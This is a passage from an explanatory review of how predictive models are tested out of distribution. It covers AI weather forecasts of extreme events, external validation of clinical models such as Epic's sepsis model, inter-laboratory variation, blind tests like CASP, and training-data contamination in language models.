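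Repeatedly running an AI model that gives a single forecast does not seem to be enough to match a physics-based ensemble. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, built 50-member ensembles from GraphCast, FuXi and a third model by slightly altering the starting conditions. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, and an AI model trained to give probabilities did better.

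### Two versions of the truth

No dataset records the exact temperature of every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against an estimate, such as ERA5 or HRES-fc0. HRES-fc0 is the starting state of each HRES forecast, and it comes from a newer version of the European Centre's model than ERA5 does, on a finer grid. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the main AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, so that no model would be penalised for systematic differences between the datasets.

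Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid with both references. They selected the records using ERA5 and changed only the data used to measure the errors. The table shows typical errors in forecasts two days ahead.

| Records | Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Heat (°C) | HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
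| Wind (m/s) | GraphCast | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES | 1.35 | 1.16 |

For the same forecasts of the same heat events, GraphCast has the lower error when scored against ERA5, but HRES does when scored against HRES-fc0. Much of this reversal is not specific to extremes, because HRES's error over all days also fell from 1.60 to 0.96 degrees when the reference changed from ERA5 to HRES-fc0. For wind, HRES was ahead with either reference, so Zhang and colleagues' finding on the strength of record winds holds up better than their finding on heat.

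When each model is scored against its own reference, GraphCast's error is 1.42 and HRES's is 0.87. This probably gives HRES easier targets, because some ERA5 records are days when ERA5 happened to be higher than the truth, and the HRES-fc0 values for those days tend to be milder. Selecting the events with HRES-fc0 as well raised HRES's error to 1.16. Zhang and colleagues also compared every model against HRES-fc0, and HRES won, as the right-hand column would suggest. But the operational GraphCast in that comparison had been fine-tuned on HRES-fc0, so an unfamiliar reference does not fully explain why it lost.

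The choice of reference dataset also affects the studies that favour AI. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Their main results use HRES-fc0, on which both AI models were fine-tuned. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records three days ahead, but the AI models had better scores at three and a half days, when it is daytime over most land. For 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 but did worst against HRES-fc0.

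Weather stations offer a check that is only partly independent of the AI models' training data, because both ERA5 and HRES-fc0 incorporate station readings. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations and defined records from each station's own history. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. At three days, these gains are less than half those measured against HRES-fc0, but they are in the same direction. The stations are the best evidence in the dispute, because copying the quirks of one dataset does not improve a model's score there.

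### Whether the records were new to the models

A value can break the record in a study without exceeding the values in a model's training data, because the study's records and the training data often cover different years.

| Study | Test year | Years that define the record | Last year of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2020 | 1979–2017 | Pangu-Weather and FuXi 2017, GraphCast 2019, operational GraphCast 2021 |
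| Wessel and colleagues | 2022 | 1979–2017 | WeatherNext 2: 2021 |
| *Beyond the record* | 2022 | 1979–2021 | GenCast-mini 2018, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast 2019, WeatherNext 2: 2021 |

HRES beat the operational GraphCast even though GraphCast had trained on data from the test year. The mismatch in Wessel and colleagues' study also favours the AI model. A temperature in 2022 could exceed the 1979–2017 maximum and still be lower than one from 2019 that WeatherNext 2 had trained on. Only *Beyond the record* uses a threshold that covers every model's training years, and its AI ensembles were still ahead on heat and cold when scored against ERA5. The mismatch is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

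A local record may not be out-of-distribution for a global model. Zhang and colleagues count a case as extrapolation if at least one variable is outside its past range for that cell and month, but these models use the same parameters everywhere on Earth. London had never reached 40 °C before July 2022, but the training data include many days that hot in southern Spain. A record for March may also be cooler than an ordinary July day in the same place. The experiments on Dubai's rainfall suggested that GraphCast can use strong events from one region to forecast them in another. An arrangement of winds and pressures that no model has trained on, however, may not break any temperature record.

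The AI ensembles' success on heat records is therefore good evidence that they can forecast heat a place has never recorded before, which is what a city planning for a heatwave needs. It is much weaker evidence that they could forecast heat beyond anything in the global archive. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation, and suggest retraining models with the extreme events left out of the training data, as in the cyclone experiments. Applying that method to a probabilistic model, with a proper scoring rule and station data as the reference, would test extrapolation while avoiding the main problems in this dispute.

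## Moving a model to a new hospital or laboratory

Global weather models learn from one dataset that describes every place in the same way, but hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and habits of ordering tests. Moving a model between hospitals therefore often causes both covariate shift and concept shift. Medical researchers use external validation to test how well a model transfers.

Researchers first freeze the model, fixing its parameters, its input processing and any threshold for acting on its output. They then run it on patients from another place or a later period and compare its predictions with what happened. For example, the ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. Its developers fitted it to 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. *Performance evaluation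 of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a later study that tested it on 894 patients recruited between 2015 and 2019. Internal validation instead tests a model on held-out patients from the original population, often chosen by a random split.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. The usual measure is AUROC, which Raonić and colleagues also used and which medical papers often shorten to AUC. It is the probability that a random patient with the condition has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Suppose a model predicts risks of 40% and 20% for two patients who turn out to have sepsis, and 30%, 10% and 5% for three who don't. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, and the model ranks five of those pairs correctly,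 so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in the external test. Dividing all its predicted risks by 100 would not change the AUC, but surgeons who followed the usual 10% threshold would then never choose the advanced operation.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The simplest measure is the ratio of observed to expected events (O:E). If 1,000 patients have an average predicted risk of death of 10%, the expected number of deaths is 100. If 65 patients die, the O:E ratio is 0.65, so the model overestimates the risk.

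The calibration slope measures whether the predicted risks are too extreme. Statisticians fit

logit(real risk) = a + b · logit(predicted risk)

where logit(p) = log(p/(1−p)) and b is the slope. The ideal value is 1. Suppose a is 0 and b is 0.5. Patients with a predicted risk of 90% then have a real risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a real risk of 25%. With 1,000 patients in each group, the model expects 1,000 events and 1,000 occur. The O:E ratio is a perfect 1, although every prediction is wrong.

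Poor calibration can matter more than a small difference in AUC. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, tested on two million patients in the UK. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration, while NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% risk threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

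Researchers developed a model of coronary artery disease at 18 European and American centres and tested it in Innsbruck. Its calibration slope there was 0.63, and it overestimated the risk even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44% of patients) than in the development data (31%). Refitting the coefficients to the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration. But a refitted model is a new model, and the patients used to refit it cannot also provide an external test of it.

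### How case mix changes the AUC

The AUC also depends on the case mix, meaning how much the patients differ. Suppose a model predicts every patient's risk exactly. In one hospital, half the patients have a risk of 10% and half a risk of 90%, and the AUC is 0.90 (counting ties as half). In another, half have a risk of 40% and half a risk of 60%, and the AUC is 0.60. The model is equally accurate in both hospitals, but the patients in the second are harder to rank because their risks are similar.

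Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a model with one predictor and an AUC of 0.92 in the development population. In a new population where the predictor had the same effect but varied 25% less, the AUC fell to 0.88, although the model was still correct. In another population, the predictor varied 50% more but its real effect was a third weaker than the model assumed. The AUC was again 0.92, although the model was now wrong. The calibration slope would have revealed the error, at about 0.67.

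They recommend a benchmark that separates the two causes. The researcher uses the model's predicted risks to simulate outcomes for the new patients many times, then calculates the AUC for the simulated outcomes. This is the AUC the model would have if its predicted risks were correct. In the population where the model was wrong, the benchmark was 0.96, well above the actual AUC of 0.92.

Nieboer and colleagues developed a model of death after brain injury on data from one trial, where its AUC was 0.71, and tested it on 14 other datasets. In one of these the AUC fell to 0.68, but a model with correct coefficients would have reached only 0.69 on those patients, so the change in case mix explained nearly all of the fall. In another the AUC was 0.69, but a model with correct coefficients would have reached 0.77 because the patients were more varied. A significance test of whether the model transfers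 to new data found no problem in ten of the 14 datasets, but wrong coefficients had a substantial effect in eight of those ten.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment improves survival. Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that regularly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

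The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the difference. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of US health agencies, and did not credit the model for scores that came after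 a clinician had acted.

The test therefore changed the hospital, the definition of sepsis and the timing rule at once, so it can't show how much accuracy the model lost through the move alone. A later study of 77,000 adults at the same health system suggests that timing mattered a lot. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives an AUC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, close to chance, for those made before a clinician had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model had partly learned to detect clinicians' suspicions, which appear in the record as tests and treatments.

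A 2023 research letter evaluated the Epic sepsis model on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. A narrower range of patient risk in those hospitals could also lower the AUC.

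### The second version in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, using data collected while the model was running in normal care (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

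| Health system | AUC | AUC before clinicians suspected sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

This is the strongest recent evidence on the model, and the AUC hardly fell when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted. But every site had tuned the model first, so the study tested four related models rather than one frozen model. Even after tuning, scores were not comparable across sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The researchers also had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

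The old version has fixed coefficients and ran in the background at all four sites, so its results are closer to a frozen-model test. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version performed better at every site, and its performance varied less between sites, but the study design doesn't separate the effect of tuning from that of a better model.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts system near Boston. Using the highest score for each patient, they found an AUC of 0.86, within the range of the tuned versions. When they instead evaluated the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. They consider the per-patient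 figure too optimistic. For patients with sepsis it uses only the eight hours before onset, but for the others it uses the whole stay, which was usually short, giving the model little time to raise a false alert.

The definition of sepsis alone can change the AUC nearly as much as a change of hospital. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used, a range of 0.09 compared with the gap of 0.10 between the best and worst of the four health systems. The AUC also varied greatly with case mix. Under the definition used for training, it was 0.92 for emergency patients who went home and 0.75 for those who were admitted.

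Studies of other intensive-care models also show that a model can fail at a new hospital even when its AUC falls only mildly. The meta-analysis *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found that the AUC usually fell less at new hospitals than earlier work had suggested. However, it cites a 2019 sepsis competition in which the fall in AUC was also mild. On a score that rewarded timely warnings, the models in that competition did worse at the new hospital than if they had made no predictions.

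### Schizophrenia treatment across five trials

Hospital records differ in many uncontrolled ways, so it should be easier to transfer a model between clinical trials with similar protocols. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. All five compared a drug with a placebo and measured symptoms on the same scale after four weeks. The researchers trained a regression model with 217 inputs, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict which of 1,513 patients would be in remission at four weeks.

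They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that the model classified correctly. Chance is 0.50.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Cross-validation within one trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Train on one trial, test on another | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Train on four trials, test on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

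The abstract describes accuracy within a trial as high, but this is true only of the 0.72 obtained by testing the model on its own training data. Accuracy fell to 0.60 in cross-validation within the trial and to 0.54 in other trials, so two-thirds of the drop happened before the model left its trial. The study is therefore strong evidence of overfitting but weaker evidence about transfer, because the model, like the climate emulators, had little accuracy left to lose.

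Some of the trials were also small, such as the trial of older adults, in which 24 of 99 patients went into remission. But each model trained on four trials used data from more than 1,000 patients, and these models did no better. The pattern also held for another type of model and for other definitions of improvement, including the percentage change in symptoms.

Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons why the models rarely transferred between trials. The patients may have differed too much, the trials may not have collected the right information, or outcomes may depend on details of each trial's setting. A model trained on one trial cannot learn the effect of anything that was the same for all its patients. Differences between patients can't be the only reason, since the models rarely transferred even between the most similar trials. In PsychiatryOnline's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis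 Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Chekroud said that models built on small samples had generated more enthusiasm than they deserved.

### Why one successful test is not enough

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should stop calling models "validated" because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

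A model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19 was tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, which gives evidence on how its performance differs between places. The 95% prediction interval shows the range of performance to expect in a new group.

| Measure | Pooled result | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| O:E ratio | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

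At one end of the O:E interval, the model predicts more than four times as many deaths as occur, and at the other it predicts about half as many. A single test could give any result in between.

Differences in measurement can affect a model in ways that an internal test does not reveal. A network that detected hip fractures in X-rays had an AUC of 0.78 on a random split. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients of similar age, sex and symptoms, and to 0.52 when they also matched on details such as scanner model and the urgency of the order. The network had apparently relied on links between fractures and hospital routine, and those links may not exist at another hospital.

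The calibration of EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying after heart surgery, worsened over time. In 2001 it predicted an average risk of 5.6% for patients in Great Britain and Ireland, and 4.1% died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.37. The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed this.

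A useful model can appear miscalibrated because doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of an event without treatment, and doctors respond with a treatment that prevents a third of the 30 expected events. Only 20 events occur, so the O:E ratio is 0.67.

Researchers sometimes declare a model validated if its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, or if the new confidence interval includes the original AUC. Van Calster and colleagues argue that these rules have no scientific basis. The simulations by Nieboer and colleagues support this criticism, since the model with the wrong coefficient would usually have passed. Van Calster and colleagues also question journals that require one external validation in every paper on a new model, because researchers could choose the one setting where the result is favourable.

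A single external test can still refute a general claim, as the Michigan test refuted the idea that Epic's first model would give useful early warnings wherever hospitals installed it. Such a test can also show that a model's predicted risks are accurate for one hospital at one time, if the sample is large enough. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group, which two of the five schizophrenia trials did not meet.

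They accept that good results from dozens of varied settings would be reassuring, though they would not guarantee good results in the next one. Their practical advice is therefore more moderate than their title suggests. They recommend testing models in many places, reporting how much the results vary, checking locally before use and continuing to monitor afterwards.

### Variation between laboratories

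An external test compares a model's predictions with someone else's measurements, which may disagree with the original ones even when the samples are identical. Four US laboratories tested this in 2026 with a rhodium catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, a first step in making fuel. They used the same catalyst and agreed protocols, but measured different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product. Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026) lists the strength of shaking or stirring as one of the main causes. The laboratories' results became more consistent after they standardised their methods further.

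If the dataset doesn't record the stirring, no model can predict its effect, as with the unrecorded change to the pendulum's rod.

The spread between laboratories therefore sets a floor for a model's error in a new one. Suppose that laboratories' measurements of the same catalyst differ from the true yield by a typical 1 percentage point, independently of each other. A model that perfectly reproduces laboratory A's results will then differ from laboratory B's by a typical √2, or about 1.4 points, so an error of 1.4 points at B is no evidence of a fault in the model. If the error is 2.0 points, the model accounts for about √(2.0² − 1.4²) = 1.4 points, assuming that its own errors are unrelated to the differences between laboratories. Training on pooled data from four laboratories would lower the floor to about 1.1 points, because their deviations partly cancel out.

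In medicine, measured error has the same lower limit when experts have to judge the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52 of them. A model that copied one radiologist perfectly would disagree with the others as often as that radiologist does.

Before moving a model, researchers can measure the floor by having both laboratories test the same samples. Without this, they can't tell whether the model or the measurements caused a larger error at the new laboratory. Either way, someone who uses the model in laboratory B gets the full 2.0 points of error. If the gap between the laboratories is constant, a few measurements of a shared reference catalyst would be enough to correct for it without retraining the model.

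## Predictions made before the answers exist

Data from an external test can still leak into a model if they were public before the developers finished it. A prospective test prevents this because researchers fix their predictions before anyone measures the outcomes. The answers therefore cannot appear in the training or pretraining data, and the developers cannot tune the model on them.

Researchers still have to publish every prediction, with a date. A team that privately makes 50 predictions, each with a 10% chance of being right, should expect about five to come true, and could appear to have a perfect record by announcing only those five.

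A blind test takes less work, since someone already has the answers and only has to keep them secret until the predictions are in. *Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026) describes one in which three chemistry professors gave Anthropic four complex molecules that their laboratories had made or were trying to make, but had not published. Three Claude models each planned a synthesis of every molecule, with one attempt at each and no access to the literature. The professors reviewed the 12 plans without knowing which model had written each one, and two professors compared the work to that of early graduate students. Some steps matched chemistry that the professors' groups had tried, which the models could not have copied from those groups' papers.

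A model can also do better in prospective tests than in retrospective ones. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. When chemists fitted known drug-like molecules into its predicted structures, the results were less accurate than with experimental structures. But when they searched for new molecules with both kinds of structure and tested the candidates in the laboratory, the two kinds did about equally well.

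### Testing on data from after the training cutoff

Most researchers test a model on existing data from after its training cutoff (the date its training data end) rather than wait for new measurements.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) applies this idea to language models that forecast events. A model whose training data run into 2024 may recall, rather than forecast, whether a country entered a recession by late 2023. The paper measures how far each question's resolution date lies from the model's training cutoff, and uses the crowd's forecast at the time to adjust for difficulty. Suppose a model's average error score is 0.12 on questions from before the cutoff and 0.20 on equally hard questions from after it. Leakage then accounts for the difference of about 0.08, and the lower score does not show how well the model will forecast future questions.

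Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date isn't enough to keep that knowledge out of its predictions. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites evidence that language models recall past economic figures even when the user tells them to use only information available at an earlier date.

A date split is weaker than a blind test partly because the answers are already public, so developers can tune a model on them. The dates can also be ambiguous, because laboratories often deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, months before the archive releases it. *BioEmu2* (2026) tested models on a benchmark of recent structures and removed 584 cases, equivalent to 22% of the original 2,600, that laboratories had deposited by the cutoff date but the archive released after it.

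### CASP

The best-known blind challenge is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which began in 1994 and runs every two years. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional structure. Laboratories that have just worked out a protein's structure, or expect to soon, give the organisers its amino acid sequence but withhold the structure. The organisers release the sequences, and research groups submit predicted structures by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures.

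The main score for single proteins, GDT_TS, is the average of four percentages. After a program lines up the predicted and measured shapes, these are the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their measured positions. If the percentages are 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the score is 70.

The sixteenth round, in 2024, had 209 registered groups, according to CASP. For single proteins, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors found the overall fold of every target. They still had trouble with truncated sequences, irregular stretches and proteins that change shape when they bind to another chain.

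Protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, were much harder. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, especially antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise. Each group got only about a quarter of these right, although most groups used AlphaFold 3 or a related model. CASP assesses complexes jointly with a sister organisation, CAPRI, which provides a second independent view of the results (Kryshtafovych, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*).

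A claim that "AI has solved protein structure prediction" therefore has good blind evidence for the folds of single proteins, but not for complexes.

### A blind challenge in drug discovery

Drug companies rarely publish the measurements they make while improving a drug candidate, so a consortium willing to share such data can run a blind test. In early 2025 the ASAP Discovery consortium, the benchmarking platform Polaris and the OpenADMET project ran one using unpublished data from ASAP's search for coronavirus drugs. Entrants predicted how strongly compounds block a viral enzyme, how the compounds fit into it, and properties such as solubility that affect what the body does with them.

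The organisers reported that older methods were still highly competitive at predicting potency, while deep learning clearly beat traditional machine learning on the absorption and metabolism properties.

### A later date does not make a case new

If a researcher times another 1,000 pendulum swings next year, all below 20 degrees, the test is prospective but provides no evidence about wider swings.

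Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested cofolding models, which predict a protein's shape together with the position, or pose, of a small molecule (ligand) bound to it. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, first released in 2025, contains 2,600 high-resolution structures from after the models' training cutoff. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, they concluded that the models largely memorise poses from their training data.

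They reached this conclusion by sorting the new structures by similarity to the training data. The similarity score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well the ligand overlaps a training ligand with how much of the surrounding pocket the two structures share. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page gives counts for a subset of 2,073 structures that excludes ligands very common in the training data.

| Similarity to the training data | Structures | Share |
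|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 76 | 4% |
| 20–50 | 527 | 25% |
| 50–80 | 993 | 48% |
| 80–100 | 477 | 23% |

All of these structures are newer than the training data, yet 71% have a similarity of at least 50, and only 4% are below 20. Suppose a model gets 80% of the structures above 50 right and 30% of those below. Its overall score would be about 65%, with most of that coming from the familiar structures.

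The original study tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, Protenix, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. An independent review on PREreview of the preprint also describes a significant decline in accuracy as similarity falls.

### Newer cofolding models and the replies

Progress on the least similar structures has been slow. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested four models and SoupFold, a method it adds to existing models, on 90 ligands with similarity below 20. Each model made 25 predictions per ligand, and the table gives the score of the one with the highest model confidence.

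| Model | Correct alone | Correct with SoupFold |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | – |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 25.6% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 24.4% |

The best result is 26 of 90 ligands, a success rate of about 29%. With so few cases, that rate is uncertain by about 5 percentage points, so the ranking of the top few is mostly noise. None of the newer models clearly beat AlphaFold 3, which dates from 2024.

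In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters found the same pattern in the technical reports of two other models, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3. Isomorphic Labs makes the most optimistic claim, reporting gains for its IsoDDE system on some of the hardest cases. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, Couteiral accepts that the gains are real but, given how little the company has released, considers the system closer to an improved AlphaFold 3 than to a step change.

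*Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that cofolding generally beat docking, the older approach of fitting a ligand into a given protein structure, though new binding poses remained a challenge. The reviewers of *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* report that cofolding with AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 was better than docking at predicting the poses and binding strengths of known ligands, but worse at picking out molecules that bind. Cofolding also missed rare changes in the protein's shape.

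Memorisation may not fully explain the low scores, since unfamiliar ligands may also be larger or more flexible. A retraining experiment like the one on cyclones would separate the two explanations. Either way, a chemist working on a new kind of target should expect a score near the 29%, not the average over all recent structures.

Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, reports that the OpenBind project has released 717 new ligand-bound structures for testing co-folding models.

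### Do language models fold proteins from memory?

Contamination is hardest to rule out in general-purpose language models, whose developers seldom publish the training data. In late 2026 several groups reported that these models could work with proteins, although nobody had built them for that purpose.

In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (December 2026), Ouyang tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins as a human expert would. Ouyang used stronger controls than earlier demonstrations had, including checks for memorisation in the model's reasoning, and concluded that such models rely on recall.

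*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested 12 AI coding agents on the proteins from CASP's sixteenth round. The agents could write their own programs but could not use other neural networks. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.2, had an average GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 without. With the databases, agents scored close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a close relative of known structure, but less than half as high as AlphaFold 3 on proteins for which the database search found no match.

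The answers to that CASP round were public long before these agents existed, so this is not a blind test. But if the agents had memorised the structures, they should have scored much higher than 24.1 without the databases. *Dream-Folding-Bench* is therefore better evidence that the agents depend on known related proteins than that they recall particular answers. *Calpha* (2026) also found little sign that chat models can recite structures. Four of them wrote out protein coordinates without tools and averaged 0.147 to 0.224 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while random chains scored 0.138 to 0.149.

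*Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested 22 language models for signs of training on protein sequences. Tu gave each model the start of 668 little-studied proteins, asked for the next amino acid, and repeated the test with the sequences shuffled. Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real sequences and 9% on the shuffled ones. The GPT and Gemini models scored almost the same on both. Recent Claude models also did better on protein families with more known members, as a model trained on sequence databases would.

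This is strong evidence that the newest Claude models trained on protein sequences, but not that they only reproduce memorised sequences. They could still predict 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and shared less than half their sequence with any earlier protein.

Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, provide the best evidence that language models do not rely on recall alone. They tested three recent models on 12 proteins whose structures the Protein Data Bank released from August 2026 onward. None of the proteins had a similar earlier structure in the archive.

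| Model | Local shape correct | Distant contacts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 76% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 69% | 28% |
| Simple guess | 57% | 2% |

"Local shape" means whether each stretch forms a helix, a strand or neither. A distant contact is a pair of amino acids far apart in the chain but close together in the folded protein. A few proteins raise the averages. Fable 5.2 got more than half of its contacts right on four of the 12 proteins, including 18 of 19 on one enzyme. It averaged about 17% on the other eight and got none right on two of them.

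They also changed a single amino acid that an enzyme needs to function, producing sequences that a model is unlikely to have memorised. Fable 5.2 classified only 3 of 58 such mutants as active, but classified all 58 as active when the change was at an unimportant position. A model could still identify the original protein and use memorised knowledge of which amino acids matter.

Other results from the same study do look like recall. The researchers tested proteins that a major database labels as inactive kinases (kinases are enzymes that attach phosphate groups). Published experiments had found activity in at least two of them, but every model still classified them as inactive.

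The recent release dates also did not guarantee that the proteins were new to the models. Fable 5.2 correctly suggested that a plant protein was a deubiquitinase, an enzyme that removes ubiquitin tags from proteins, but a preprint had described the protein family's function eight months before the structure was released. Most of the other sequences were already public too, and Mungall and Joachimiak did not establish when any model's training data ended.

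Whether this counts as "recall" depends partly on the definition. The evidence fits models that have learned patterns shared by related proteins and can apply them to new members of a family, but it gives little support to the claim that they can fold proteins unlike any they have trained on. Laboratory tests of newly designed proteins avoid the problem that the answers may already be published, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports evidence of binding to five targets. However, a newly designed protein can still resemble known ones.

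### Language models that stop at a chosen year

Another way to control contamination is to train a language model only on text from before a chosen date. Anything discovered later can then serve as a test. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes some of the attempts.

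Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, then gave it observations that had led to quantum mechanics and relativity. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. But the model mostly failed, often by imitating the style of old physics texts without correctly relating the observations to each other.

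Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that their model also correctly identified who was US president in 1936. Franklin Roosevelt was first elected in 1932, so the model should not have known this.

Later knowledge can enter a model's training data when a library records the wrong date for a document or a scan includes text that someone added much later. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Fine-tuning can also introduce later knowledge, because the examples that teach a model to follow instructions are usually modern. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) used a current language model to remove fine-tuning examples that mention real people, events or dates. This filters out obvious references,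 but some modern ideas may remain.

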